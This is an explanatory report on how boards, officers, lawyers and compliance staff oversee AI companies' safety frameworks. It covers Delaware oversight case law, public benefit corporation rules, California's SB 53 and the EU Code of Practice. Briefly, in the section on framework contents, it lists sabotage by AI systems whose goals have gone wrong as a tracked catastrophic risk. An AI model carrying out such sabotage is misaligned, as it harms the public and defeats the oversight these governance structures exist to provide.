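# Board Oversight of AI Safety Frameworks, and the Work of Legal and Compliance Teams

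## Safety frameworks and the people who handle them

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI company will assess the most severe risks from its models, what protections it will add as the models grow more capable, and who in the company is responsible for that work. Companies also call these documents frontier safety policies, where "frontier" means the most capable current models. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Some laws, including California's SB 53, now require large developers to have a framework, but the company still writes it, carries it out and decides when to change it.

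A safety framework's effectiveness depends on the company's arrangements for holding people to it. A rule against releasing a dangerous model has little effect until someone is responsible for measuring the danger and someone has the power to refuse the release. These duties and powers fall to directors, officers, lawyers, compliance staff and auditors, most of whom did this kind of work in other industries long before AI policies existed.

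### What a framework contains

Most frameworks have four parts: a list of risks, a set of capability thresholds, the safeguards that go with each threshold, and governance rules.

The frameworks deliberately cover a short list of risks. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses only "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of a system to speed up AI research). OpenAI removed political persuasion from the list in 2025 because persuasion did not meet the definition, and now handles it under other policies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning,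 without setting a numerical threshold. Its list covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems whose goals have gone wrong, and the automation of research.

A capability threshold describes an ability that would call for stronger protection if a model had it. OpenAI's entry on biological and chemical weapons is typical. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a person with only basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI expects such a model to lead to more frequent attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups. It must therefore keep the model under stricter security and have protections against misuse in place before releasing it to outsiders. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent or can take a biological threat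 through the whole production cycle without human help. At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

People have to decide whether a model has crossed such a line. Test scores inform the decision at OpenAI, but its framework leaves the finding to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic has moved further toward relying on judgment. Earlier versions of its framework listed the controls that each level required, but in version 3.4 Anthropic asks developers across the industry to make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. The people who judge the evidence usually work for the company that wants to release the model.

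Events in 2026 show how much a framework's wording can matter. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a rating OpenAI confirmed on September 1. The company had paused one type of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run of that type on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was also redrafting the framework, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported. OpenAI had anticipated in the 2025 text that it would update the framework before any model reached Critical, so the redraft did not violate it. But OpenAI was applying a threshold and rewriting the document that contains it within the same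 few weeks.

The governance rules assign this work to specific people. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member responsible for carrying out the RSP. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders who review test results and recommend safeguards to management. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks it examined, while only nine had capability thresholds and only eight stated conditions for halting development. The accountability figure somewhat overstates the companies' accountability, because METR also counted mere intentions to set up oversight.

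### How the frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) in 2023, and Anthropic's first RSP took effect on September 19 of that year. It paired levels of capability with required protections, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), the 2023 policy also committed the company to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the protections in place in time, and created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

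A few days later the practice became almost an industry norm. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

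The commitments give little detail on who does what. Under the sixth of the eight, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agree to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. It does not mention a board, a named officer or an auditor. Each signatory could design its own arrangements, which is one reason they differ so much.

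The promise was not legally binding. Four more companies joined after the summit, and by December 2025, most of a year after the deadline, METR counted twelve published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead of publishing a framework, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. GovAI describes the voluntary texts as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

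Companies also keep changing what they have published. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the RSP, five of them from 2026.

### Directors, managers and officers

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors who form the board. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Management, meaning the chief executive and the people who report to them, runs the business day to day. The board approves the largest decisions and oversees how management handles the rest, and directors who neglect that oversight can in principle face personal liability. Most directors have other jobs and meet a handful of times a year, so they depend heavily on what management chooses to bring them.

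Boards give detailed work to committees, small groups of directors who have time to read the papers. Nearly every large company has an audit committee that oversees the accounts, and some have a committee for risk or safety. A committee's powers come from the board and the company's founding documents, and may be limited to asking questions.

Below the board, four officers matter for a safety framework:

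- The general counsel heads the company's lawyers, who advise it on its legal obligations and defend it against claims.
- The chief compliance officer turns laws and company policies into procedures and monitors whether staff follow them.
- The chief risk officer, a post most common in banks and insurers, keeps track of the company's main risks and warns when they exceed the limits the board has accepted.
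- The head of internal audit leads the staff who test whether controls work, and reports to the board rather than to the managers under test.

An AI company may merge some of these posts or leave one empty. The RSO has no exact counterpart among them. Anthropic designed the RSP around catastrophic risk and handles legal requirements that go beyond it in separate documents. The RSO may therefore find that the company has followed the RSP while the general counsel still has a legal problem to solve, or the reverse.

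Anthropic and OpenAI also have unusual governance at board level. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They select part of its board, and the board consults them on changes to the RSP. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI's for-profit business, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board oversees safety and security decisions.

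### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide the work of controlling risk into three "lines", a scheme promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is the people who take risks in running the business. The second sets controls, advises on them and monitors whether they hold. The third, internal audit, checks everyone else's work and reports to the board. In a bank, a loan officer lends money, a credit-risk department sets lending limits and monitors whether loan officers follow them, and an auditor reviews a sample of loan files to check whether the limits worked in practice. The scheme separates these roles because people who gain from a decision may judge its risks poorly.

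Some parts of an AI company are easy to place in the three lines model. The teams that train and sell models take the risks, so they are the first line. A compliance team that tracks deadlines and required reports belongs to the second line, which monitors risk, and an internal auditor who later checks whether those reports were accurate belongs to the third. Outside reviewers and auditors are not part of any of the three lines.

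A safety research team is harder to place because it does two jobs. It builds parts of the product, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons, which is first-line work. It also checks the product by running the tests that show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the testers may sit next to the team whose filter did badly. Under the RSP, Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic then asks colleagues to look for gaps and weak methods in the draft. Their criticism is useful, but they do not work in a department with a separate chain of command.

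OpenAI's SAG does second-line work, since it reviews the evidence on each model and oversees adherence to the framework. But its independence from the first line is limited because management appoints its members and chair, the members serve for one year at a time, and management can decide without it.

The RSO fits worst. Under the RSP, this officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, and each approval is a decision to take a risk. The same officer oversees how the company carries out the policy, receives reports of possible violations, and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear. If an employee believes a release broke the RSP, their complaint may go to the same officer who approved the release based on their own reading of the rule.

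There is a reasonable case for combining the jobs, because few people understand both the policy and the models, and a monitor who cannot withhold a signature is easy to ignore. Banks do something similar when they require the risk department to approve very large loans, and the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 revision of the model allows companies to blend the first two lines if internal audit stays independent. An RSO who checks a release that other people want is acting as a control. The difficulty is in checking whether the RSO's own approval was sound. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff report to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO, and by also sending complaints about the RSO's own conduct to a board member. Those rules only help once somebody complains. To catch a mistake that nobody has noticed, the company needs a reviewer who had no part in the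 approval.

A company can also mix checking compliance with changing the rules, without any one officer being at fault. Anthropic (2026), in its online log of changes to the RSP, describes a review of its first year under the policy. The company had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the danger minimal, concluded that it needed to track compliance better, and lengthened the interval to six months. The disclosure is to its credit, since outsiders would have struggled to discover a three-day delay. But Anthropic found the breach and relaxed the rule in the same review, whereas an internal auditor would normally have reported the missed deadline and left others to decide whether the deadline was sensible.

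### Five decision rights

The three lines group people by the work they do, but they don't establish who can stop whom. Decision rights, the separate powers that different people hold over a decision, help to clarify this. There are five, and a school trip involves all of them.

| Decision right | What the holder can do | On a school trip |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Put a plan forward | A teacher suggests taking the class to a museum |
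| Approve | Give the consent that the plan needs | The head teacher signs the form, and until then nobody books a coach |
| Veto | Stop a plan that others support | The safety officer calls the trip off because of a storm |
| Be consulted | Give an opinion before the decision | Parents comment on the date, and the head may keep it anyway |
| Be informed | Learn what others have decided | The kitchen hears how many lunches to leave out |

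Approval and veto powers differ in what happens when the holder does nothing. If a school trip needs the head teacher's signature, it doesn't happen until the head teacher signs, but if a safety officer can only veto it, the trip goes ahead even if the officer never looks at the forecast. A board that must approve a decision will therefore see it beforehand, whereas a board that can only overturn one has to find out about it in time.

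Company documents often grant several of these rights in one sentence, and it can be surprising which body gets the stronger right. When Anthropic picks outside experts to review a Risk Report, the RSP requires it to consult the board and get the LTBT's approval. Under the policy, the trustees can block a candidate, while the directors are entitled only to give an opinion.

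## The directors' legal duty to oversee

A company's own documents determine which decision rights its directors hold over a safety framework, but company law also imposes a duty on directors regardless of what those documents say. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit business are both Delaware companies, and Delaware's judges expect directors to make a good-faith effort to find out what is going wrong inside the company and to act on what they learn. Lawyers call this the duty of oversight, or the Caremark duty, after the case that established it.

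The duty to oversee requires directors to try to stay informed. It does not require them to prevent harm or judge a danger correctly, and they owe damages only if they knew they were neglecting the duty.

### From Caremark to McDonald's

Caremark International provided health care to patients whose bills the government often paid. Federal law prohibited paying doctors to refer such patients, and Caremark had research and consulting contracts with doctors who referred them. Prosecutors charged the company with paying for referrals, and it pleaded guilty to mail fraud. The case cost Caremark about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the wrongdoing.

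In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery was asked to approve a settlement. He used the case to revisit a 1963 ruling in which the Delaware Supreme Court had said that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage". Allen agreed that directors may assume their employees are honest. But he reasoned that directors cannot supervise a company without information, so they must try in good faith to make sure that a reporting system exists and gives them timely, accurate information, including on whether the company is obeying the law. The directors may decide how detailed the system should be.

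Allen thought Caremark's directors had almost certainly done enough. They had an internal audit plan, an ethics committee and advice from lawyers that the contracts were legal. Relying on that advice turned out badly, but he did not think the board's failure to foresee this, or the amount the company had to pay, suggested a breach of duty.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a suit over a bank whose staff had failed to report suspicious transactions. The bank's directors won because they had a reasonable reporting system. Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care, the obligation to be diligent, but the Supreme Court placed it under the duty of loyalty, the obligation to act honestly in the company's interest. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.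 Directors can be personally liable for failed oversight even under such a charter, though only with proof that they acted in bad faith.

Since *Stone*, shareholders have had two ways to make the claim, which the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) sets out:

- The directors completely failed to set up any reporting system or controls.
- The directors set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so missed or ignored its warnings.

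Either way, the directors must have known that they were failing in their duties. Simple inattention is not enough.

The leading modern case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Three people died, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. The lower court had dismissed the shareholders' suit, and the Supreme Court revived it. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the shareholders claimed the directors had no reasonable system for monitoring a "mission critical" matter. Blue Bell's managers had followed some food regulations, but the judges did not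 accept this as evidence of board oversight.

Boeing's shareholders relied on the same reasoning after two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of their claims against the directors proceed. She had to assume that the shareholders' account was true, and no trial ever tested it. On that account, the board's first call after the first crash was optional, the directors chose in February 2019 to delay investigating the aircraft, and they set aside no meeting time for its safety until April, after regulators had grounded the fleet. The directors replied that they had followed the plane's certification, but Zurn found that they had done so to track production and revenue. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the ruling in a series of cases in which product-safety disasters exposed directors to possible personal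 liability.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that officers owe the same duty of oversight as directors, though generally only within their own areas. Shareholders had sued the company's head of human resources over a culture of sexual harassment, to which they alleged he had personally contributed. Under the ruling, officers must gather information, deal with warnings and pass them upwards. They cannot ignore credible evidence that the company is breaking the law just because it concerns another department. At an AI company, the general counsel would owe this duty. The RSO would too, if the post makes its holder a corporate officer in the legal sense.

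Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that Laster dismissed the case five weeks later. He found that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the directors responded to the warnings in bad faith. The claim against the officer then also failed, for a procedural reason that defeats many of these suits.

### Why most claims fail

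An oversight claim belongs to the company, which suffered the loss, so the board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must show that asking the board would be futile, typically because at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The shareholder must support this argument with specific facts before being able to question witnesses or search the company's emails. McDonald's directors faced no substantial likelihood of liability, so it was up to them whether to sue the officer.

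Delaware gives shareholders a limited right to inspect company records, and a suit over failed oversight often depends on what the minutes contain. A 2025 amendment to Delaware law made formal records more important by limiting most requests to documents such as minutes and board papers. The minutes at Blue Bell and Boeing recorded almost nothing about safety in the critical months, and the judges inferred that the directors had made no real effort. The directors would have had a much better chance of getting the cases dismissed if the minutes had shown regular discussion of safety, even poor discussion. Weil Gotshal (2021) concluded from the Boeing case that directors should document their oversight of safety in a form they can later produce.

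Delaware courts also routinely reject the argument that because wrongdoing occurred, the controls must have been bad and the board must have known, as Zurn observed in Boeing. Allen had called the oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and he defended the difficulty on the grounds that an easier test would deter capable people from becoming directors. That worry is reasonable in most industries, but at a company whose products might contribute to thousands of deaths, such a difficult test leaves directors a great deal of room to make mistakes without being held liable.

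### Business risk and broken laws

Oversight claims are most likely to succeed when the company has broken a law. After Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, its shareholders argued that the directors had ignored plain signs of trouble in the housing market. In 2009 Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims, because those signs pointed to a worsening market and not to misconduct inside the bank. Companies make money by taking risks, and he did not think the duty of oversight should make directors liable for failing to predict the future.

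The SolarWinds case applied the distinction to computer security. SolarWinds, which sold software for managing IT systems, suffered a major breach in 2020, and shareholders claimed that its directors had failed to oversee the risk. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit on September 6, 2022, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2022). He saw no credible allegation that the company had violated "positive law", meaning statutes and regulations rather than good practice. Without such a law, he wrote in a passage quoted by SC Media, deciding how much effort to put into stopping criminals means evaluating business risk, "the quintessential board function". Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* notes that surviving oversight claims have generally involved violations of law.

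A terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen is this kind of outside criminal. If an attack succeeded, the developer's directors would compare themselves with the directors of SolarWinds, since somebody else committed the crime. The comparison would help them less if the model had done the damage on its own, because the case would look more like one in which an aircraft's software forces it into a dive.

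### Is severe AI risk "mission critical"?

The case for saying that the boards of AI companies must monitor severe risk themselves runs as follows:

1. Directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor, at board level, the safety and compliance risks that are critical to their company's business.
2. A risk is critical in this sense if the company depends on a product that can kill people when something goes wrong with it.
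3. A frontier developer depends on its models, and its own safety framework describes how a model could contribute to mass deaths.
4. Its directors must therefore monitor that risk themselves, and cannot leave it wholly to management.

The first premise is settled law. The third is strong for Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell little besides access to their models, and weaker for Alphabet or Microsoft, where models are one business among several. Directors would struggle to argue that the danger is fanciful when their own company has published a description of it.

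An objector would do best to challenge the second premise. Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under outside safety regulation, and Zurn mentioned this when she called aircraft safety mission critical. A voluntary safety framework is not law, and a company that departs from it has broken its own promise. The objector can argue that how closely directors monitor such promises is a business judgment, like Citigroup's judgment about mortgages.

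But some of the promises have become law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the European Union's AI Act imposes related duties, so a company that ignores its framework may now be breaking the law. Jenner & Block's *Evolving Caremark Duties Related to Cybersecurity Risks* drew a similar lesson from SolarWinds, that directors should work to ensure that the company complies with any binding cybersecurity rules.

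This reply largely succeeds, but only for the document the statute covers. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the California and EU requirements and kept the Preparedness Framework as a separate, voluntary document. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the newer document a narrower and weaker version of the older one. If that is right, OpenAI's directors have a legal reason to monitor the weaker document but mainly a prudential reason to monitor the stronger one. Delaware's courts do not appear to have ruled on an oversight claim about any frontier developer's framework, so the whole argument remains untested.

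### A board that never discusses its framework

A hypothetical Delaware company sells one AI model. In its published safety framework, the company promises that staff will test whether each new version can help people make biological weapons, and will hold back any version that crosses a stated threshold. For two years its seven directors discuss revenue, hiring and data centres, but never the framework. Managers in a hurry skip the tests on a new version. A terrorist group uses that version to produce a pathogen, people die, and the company loses $3 billion in legal settlements and cancelled contracts. A shareholder obtains the board minutes and sues the directors.

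The minutes would look familiar to a Delaware judge. The first two columns below give what shareholders alleged in the earlier cases.

| Blue Bell | Boeing | The imaginary AI company |
|---|---|---|
| No board committee dealt with food safety | No committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety until April 2019 | No committee is responsible for the framework |
| The board had no schedule for considering food safety | The board gave aircraft safety no regular time until after the second crash | The directors have no date for reviewing test results |
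| No process required managers to keep the board informed | Staff had no internal channel for bringing safety concerns to the board | Nobody has to tell the board about a skipped test |
| Managers passed on good news but not important bad reports | The audit committee heard about supply chains and legal issues after the first crash | The directors hear about sales and launch dates |

In the case without a statute, the shareholder can show that the directors made no effort, which is most of what Blue Bell's shareholders had to show. But the company broke a promise rather than a law, and a third party committed the crime. The directors would cite SolarWinds and would probably win, because such claims rarely survive. The framework helps the shareholder by proving that the company knew of the danger. It might also help show that the company acted illegally, since telling customers or investors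 that it ran tests it had skipped may have broken the laws against deceiving them.

If a statute also requires the company to follow its published framework, skipping the tests is a violation of law on the company's most important safety matter, and the board had no way to learn of it. The directors could not defend themselves by pointing out that the company had published its framework on time, just as Boeing's directors could not rely on the certification of the 737 MAX. The suit would probably survive a motion to dismiss. To win at trial, the shareholder would still need to prove that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and that the neglect caused the loss. Causation would be difficult to prove if the skipped tests would have missed the danger anyway.

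Even then, different facts could greatly weaken the shareholder's case. Suppose the managers had run every promised test and found nothing, and the attack had happened anyway. The company would have obeyed the statute, and the board's silence would matter much less. Or suppose the directors had spent half an hour each quarter on the framework and asked weak questions. They would have had a reporting system, and the shareholder would have to prove that they consciously ignored a warning from it.

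So the duty gives a board a reason to put safety on its agenda but does little to improve the discussion. Boeing's shareholders described examples of both stronger and weaker oversight. One Boeing director, Arthur Collins, recalled that at the medical device company Medtronic he had begun every board meeting with product quality and safety, before finances. Boeing's board created a committee on aircraft safety in April 2019, but one director was the only board member at more than half of its eighteen fact-finding sessions. A court would probably treat either approach as a good-faith effort.

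### What shareholder suits achieve

Damages in an oversight suit go to the company, because the company owns the claim. The families of people killed by a pathogen would need to bring their own suits. An oversight suit benefits the public through deterrence and any reforms that a settlement brings.

The directors paid nothing in the original Caremark settlement. The company promised to stop paying for referrals, and the board agreed to set up a compliance committee that would meet at least four times a year, although it already had a committee doing similar work. Allen described the settlement's benefits as "very modest" and awarded the shareholders' lawyers $816,000 in fees.

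Later settlements have been larger. Boeing's directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In 2025 Alphabet settled a suit that accused its leaders of exposing the company to antitrust liability. It promised to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a board committee for risk and compliance. The same year, Meta's directors settled for $190 million on the second day of a trial over Facebook's handling of users' data. The shareholders had sought about $8 billion, much of it to recover a $5 billion penalty that the company had paid to the Federal Trade Commission.

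These sums are modest in context. Alphabet's promise comes to $50 million a year, which the company will spend on itself, and its revenue in 2024 was $350 billion. Meta's shareholders recovered about 2% of what they had asked for, seven years after the litigation began, and the settlement spared the directors a judgment on their conduct. Alphabet's new committee may be more useful than the money, since it gives some directors a standing reason to ask about compliance. Both suits also rested on specific laws or orders that the company had allegedly violated. Shareholders suing an AI company would want similar laws or orders to rely on, and those covering safety frameworks are only now being put in place.

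### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's for-profit business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). The directors of an ordinary company run it for the long-term benefit of its shareholders, but Delaware law requires the directors of a PBC to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

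The balancing rule mainly gives directors freedom to decide. They comply if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Directors who weigh the evidence are well protected against shareholder claims whether they release on time or delay for three months of extra testing, at a cost of $1 billion. An ordinary board already has much of this freedom, because courts rarely second-guess a business decision made in good faith. PBC status matters most when directors want to give up profit for a public good and cannot plausibly claim that the company will gain from it later.

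Few people can enforce the directors' balancing duty. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company may sue over it. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake is worth $10 billion, and investors who hold that much have usually invested to make a profit. Members of the public cannot sue, even though the public benefit is meant to be for them.

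Directors must meet the duty of oversight as well as the balancing rule, and the 2% minimum does not apply to an ordinary oversight claim. The charter may strengthen such a claim. If a company's stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly, its directors will struggle to argue that the dangers of its models are a side issue.

### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI's directors have to follow a stricter rule on safety and security issues. Under the restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the for-profit company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission when deciding these issues, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

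A director might have to choose between releasing a model now and testing it for four more weeks. Under the ordinary PBC rule, the director could weigh a month of lost revenue against the risk. Under the mission-only rule, the shareholders' loss does not count. But the mission is broader than safety, so the director could still argue that people would benefit from having the model sooner, or that the revenue would pay for research that the mission needs.

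Much also depends on what "safety and security" means. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The coalition reads it broadly, to include how staff test an unreleased model, how closely they supervise it, and how soon they resume training after an incident such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. It also asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A narrower reading would cover only formal decisions about whether a model is safe to release. The directors could then weigh shareholders' profits when setting the monitoring budget or the pace of training, and those choices can determine how dangerous a model is by the time anyone considers releasing it.

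The broad reading fits the rule's purpose better. But nearly every large decision at an AI company affects safety in some way, and a rule that covered them all would leave directors almost no room to consider shareholders' interests. OpenAI's investors presumably did not think they were agreeing to that. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the contract that gives the SSC a right of approval over safety and security matters, as the coalition asks.

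The Not For Private Gain coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, citing the Hugging Face incident and others. The evidence for that rating is weak. The rule governs what directors consider, but employees made many of the decisions the coalition lists, and nobody outside the company has seen the directors' reasoning. Delaware judges reject arguments that infer a board's motives from a bad outcome. The coalition has a stronger argument when it says that the public cannot check compliance with a rule whose scope is secret.

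Enforcement falls mainly to the two attorneys general and to the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. However, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A shareholder could in principle sue as well, arguing that directors who knowingly decided a safety question on the basis of profit had violated the charter in bad faith. But shareholders may have little incentive to enforce a rule that requires directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests.

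## Laws that make internal governance compulsory

Shareholders have a much better chance of holding directors liable when the company has broken a law, and until recently there was little law on safety frameworks. California has required large developers to have a framework since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union has rules for the most capable general-purpose models. California lets each developer design its own internal arrangements and then requires the developer to follow them, while the EU describes good arrangements in some detail.

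### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

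A large developer must write a framework, publish it, carry it out and comply with it. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects on which the developer must describe its approach. Four of them bear on who does what inside the company:

- how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house
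- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- how it revisits and updates the framework
- how it sets up "internal governance practices" to make sure that staff carry out all of these processes

The last item is the statute's only general requirement on internal governance, and it does not mention a board, a named officer or any separation between the people who build models and those who check them. A developer whose framework lets the head of product decide alone whether each model is safe enough to release would have a poor framework, but it would still have described its governance practices. A developer that promises more oversight takes on more legal risk. If its framework says that a board committee will approve every release and its managers skip the committee once, it has failed to comply with its own framework and can be fined.

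The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, it could loosen a rule on March 1, release a model under the looser rule on March 2, and explain the change on March 31. The public would have some earlier notice because the developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps the developer took under its framework.

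Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. It must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, and if people are in imminent danger it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. To meet these deadlines, compliance staff need to hear about incidents from engineers quickly. SB 53 also protects staff who report dangers, and requires the company to share anonymous internal reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

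A separate provision bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California Legislature analysis. An earlier version would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a developer that skipped ten tests might face one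 penalty or ten. Even ten would be unlikely to change a decision about a valuable model. A finding that the company broke the law could cost it more than the penalties, since shareholders could use the finding in an oversight suit.

### The European Union's four responsibilities

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models on the European market. A model falls into this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, unless its provider successfully contests the classification. The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Code includes the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

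Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

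Signatories agree to define who is responsible for managing severe risk at every level of the organisation. The Code divides the work into four responsibilities and suggests who should hold each.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Suggested holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
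| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives whose work can create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management, checking it and conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Giving the overseeing body an assessment of whether the risk management is adequate | A chief audit executive or head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit team and outside reviewers where appropriate |

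This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. The first line owns the risk, the second supports and monitors its management, and the third provides assurance. The most demanding condition is that the monitoring executive must not also be responsible for the activities that create the risk. For example, a head of research can own the risk of a new model but cannot be the executive who monitors how the company manages it.

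A signatory must allocate the responsibilities in a way that suits its structure, but it does not have to copy the table. If it follows all four suggestions where appropriate, it is presumed to have met this requirement. Smaller companies get simpler options, such as giving oversight to a single board member. The developer whose head of product decides everything would lose the presumption and would have to persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that its arrangement was good enough. In California, the same developer would mainly have to describe the arrangement accurately.

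Under the Code, management bodies must also ensure that the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team cannot test a model properly if it has to wait for chips that the product teams are using.

Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework is inadequate or staff are not following it. The assessment must list each failure to follow the framework, the reasons for the failure, and a plan to fix any problem that could recur. Anthropic did this kind of review after its first year under the RSP, before any such rule applied.

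The AI Office receives the full, unredacted framework within five business days of its approval, and updates on the same schedule. The public may get only a summary. In California, a developer publishes its framework rather than only a summary, but may redact it to protect trade secrets or security, so officials may not see the full text.

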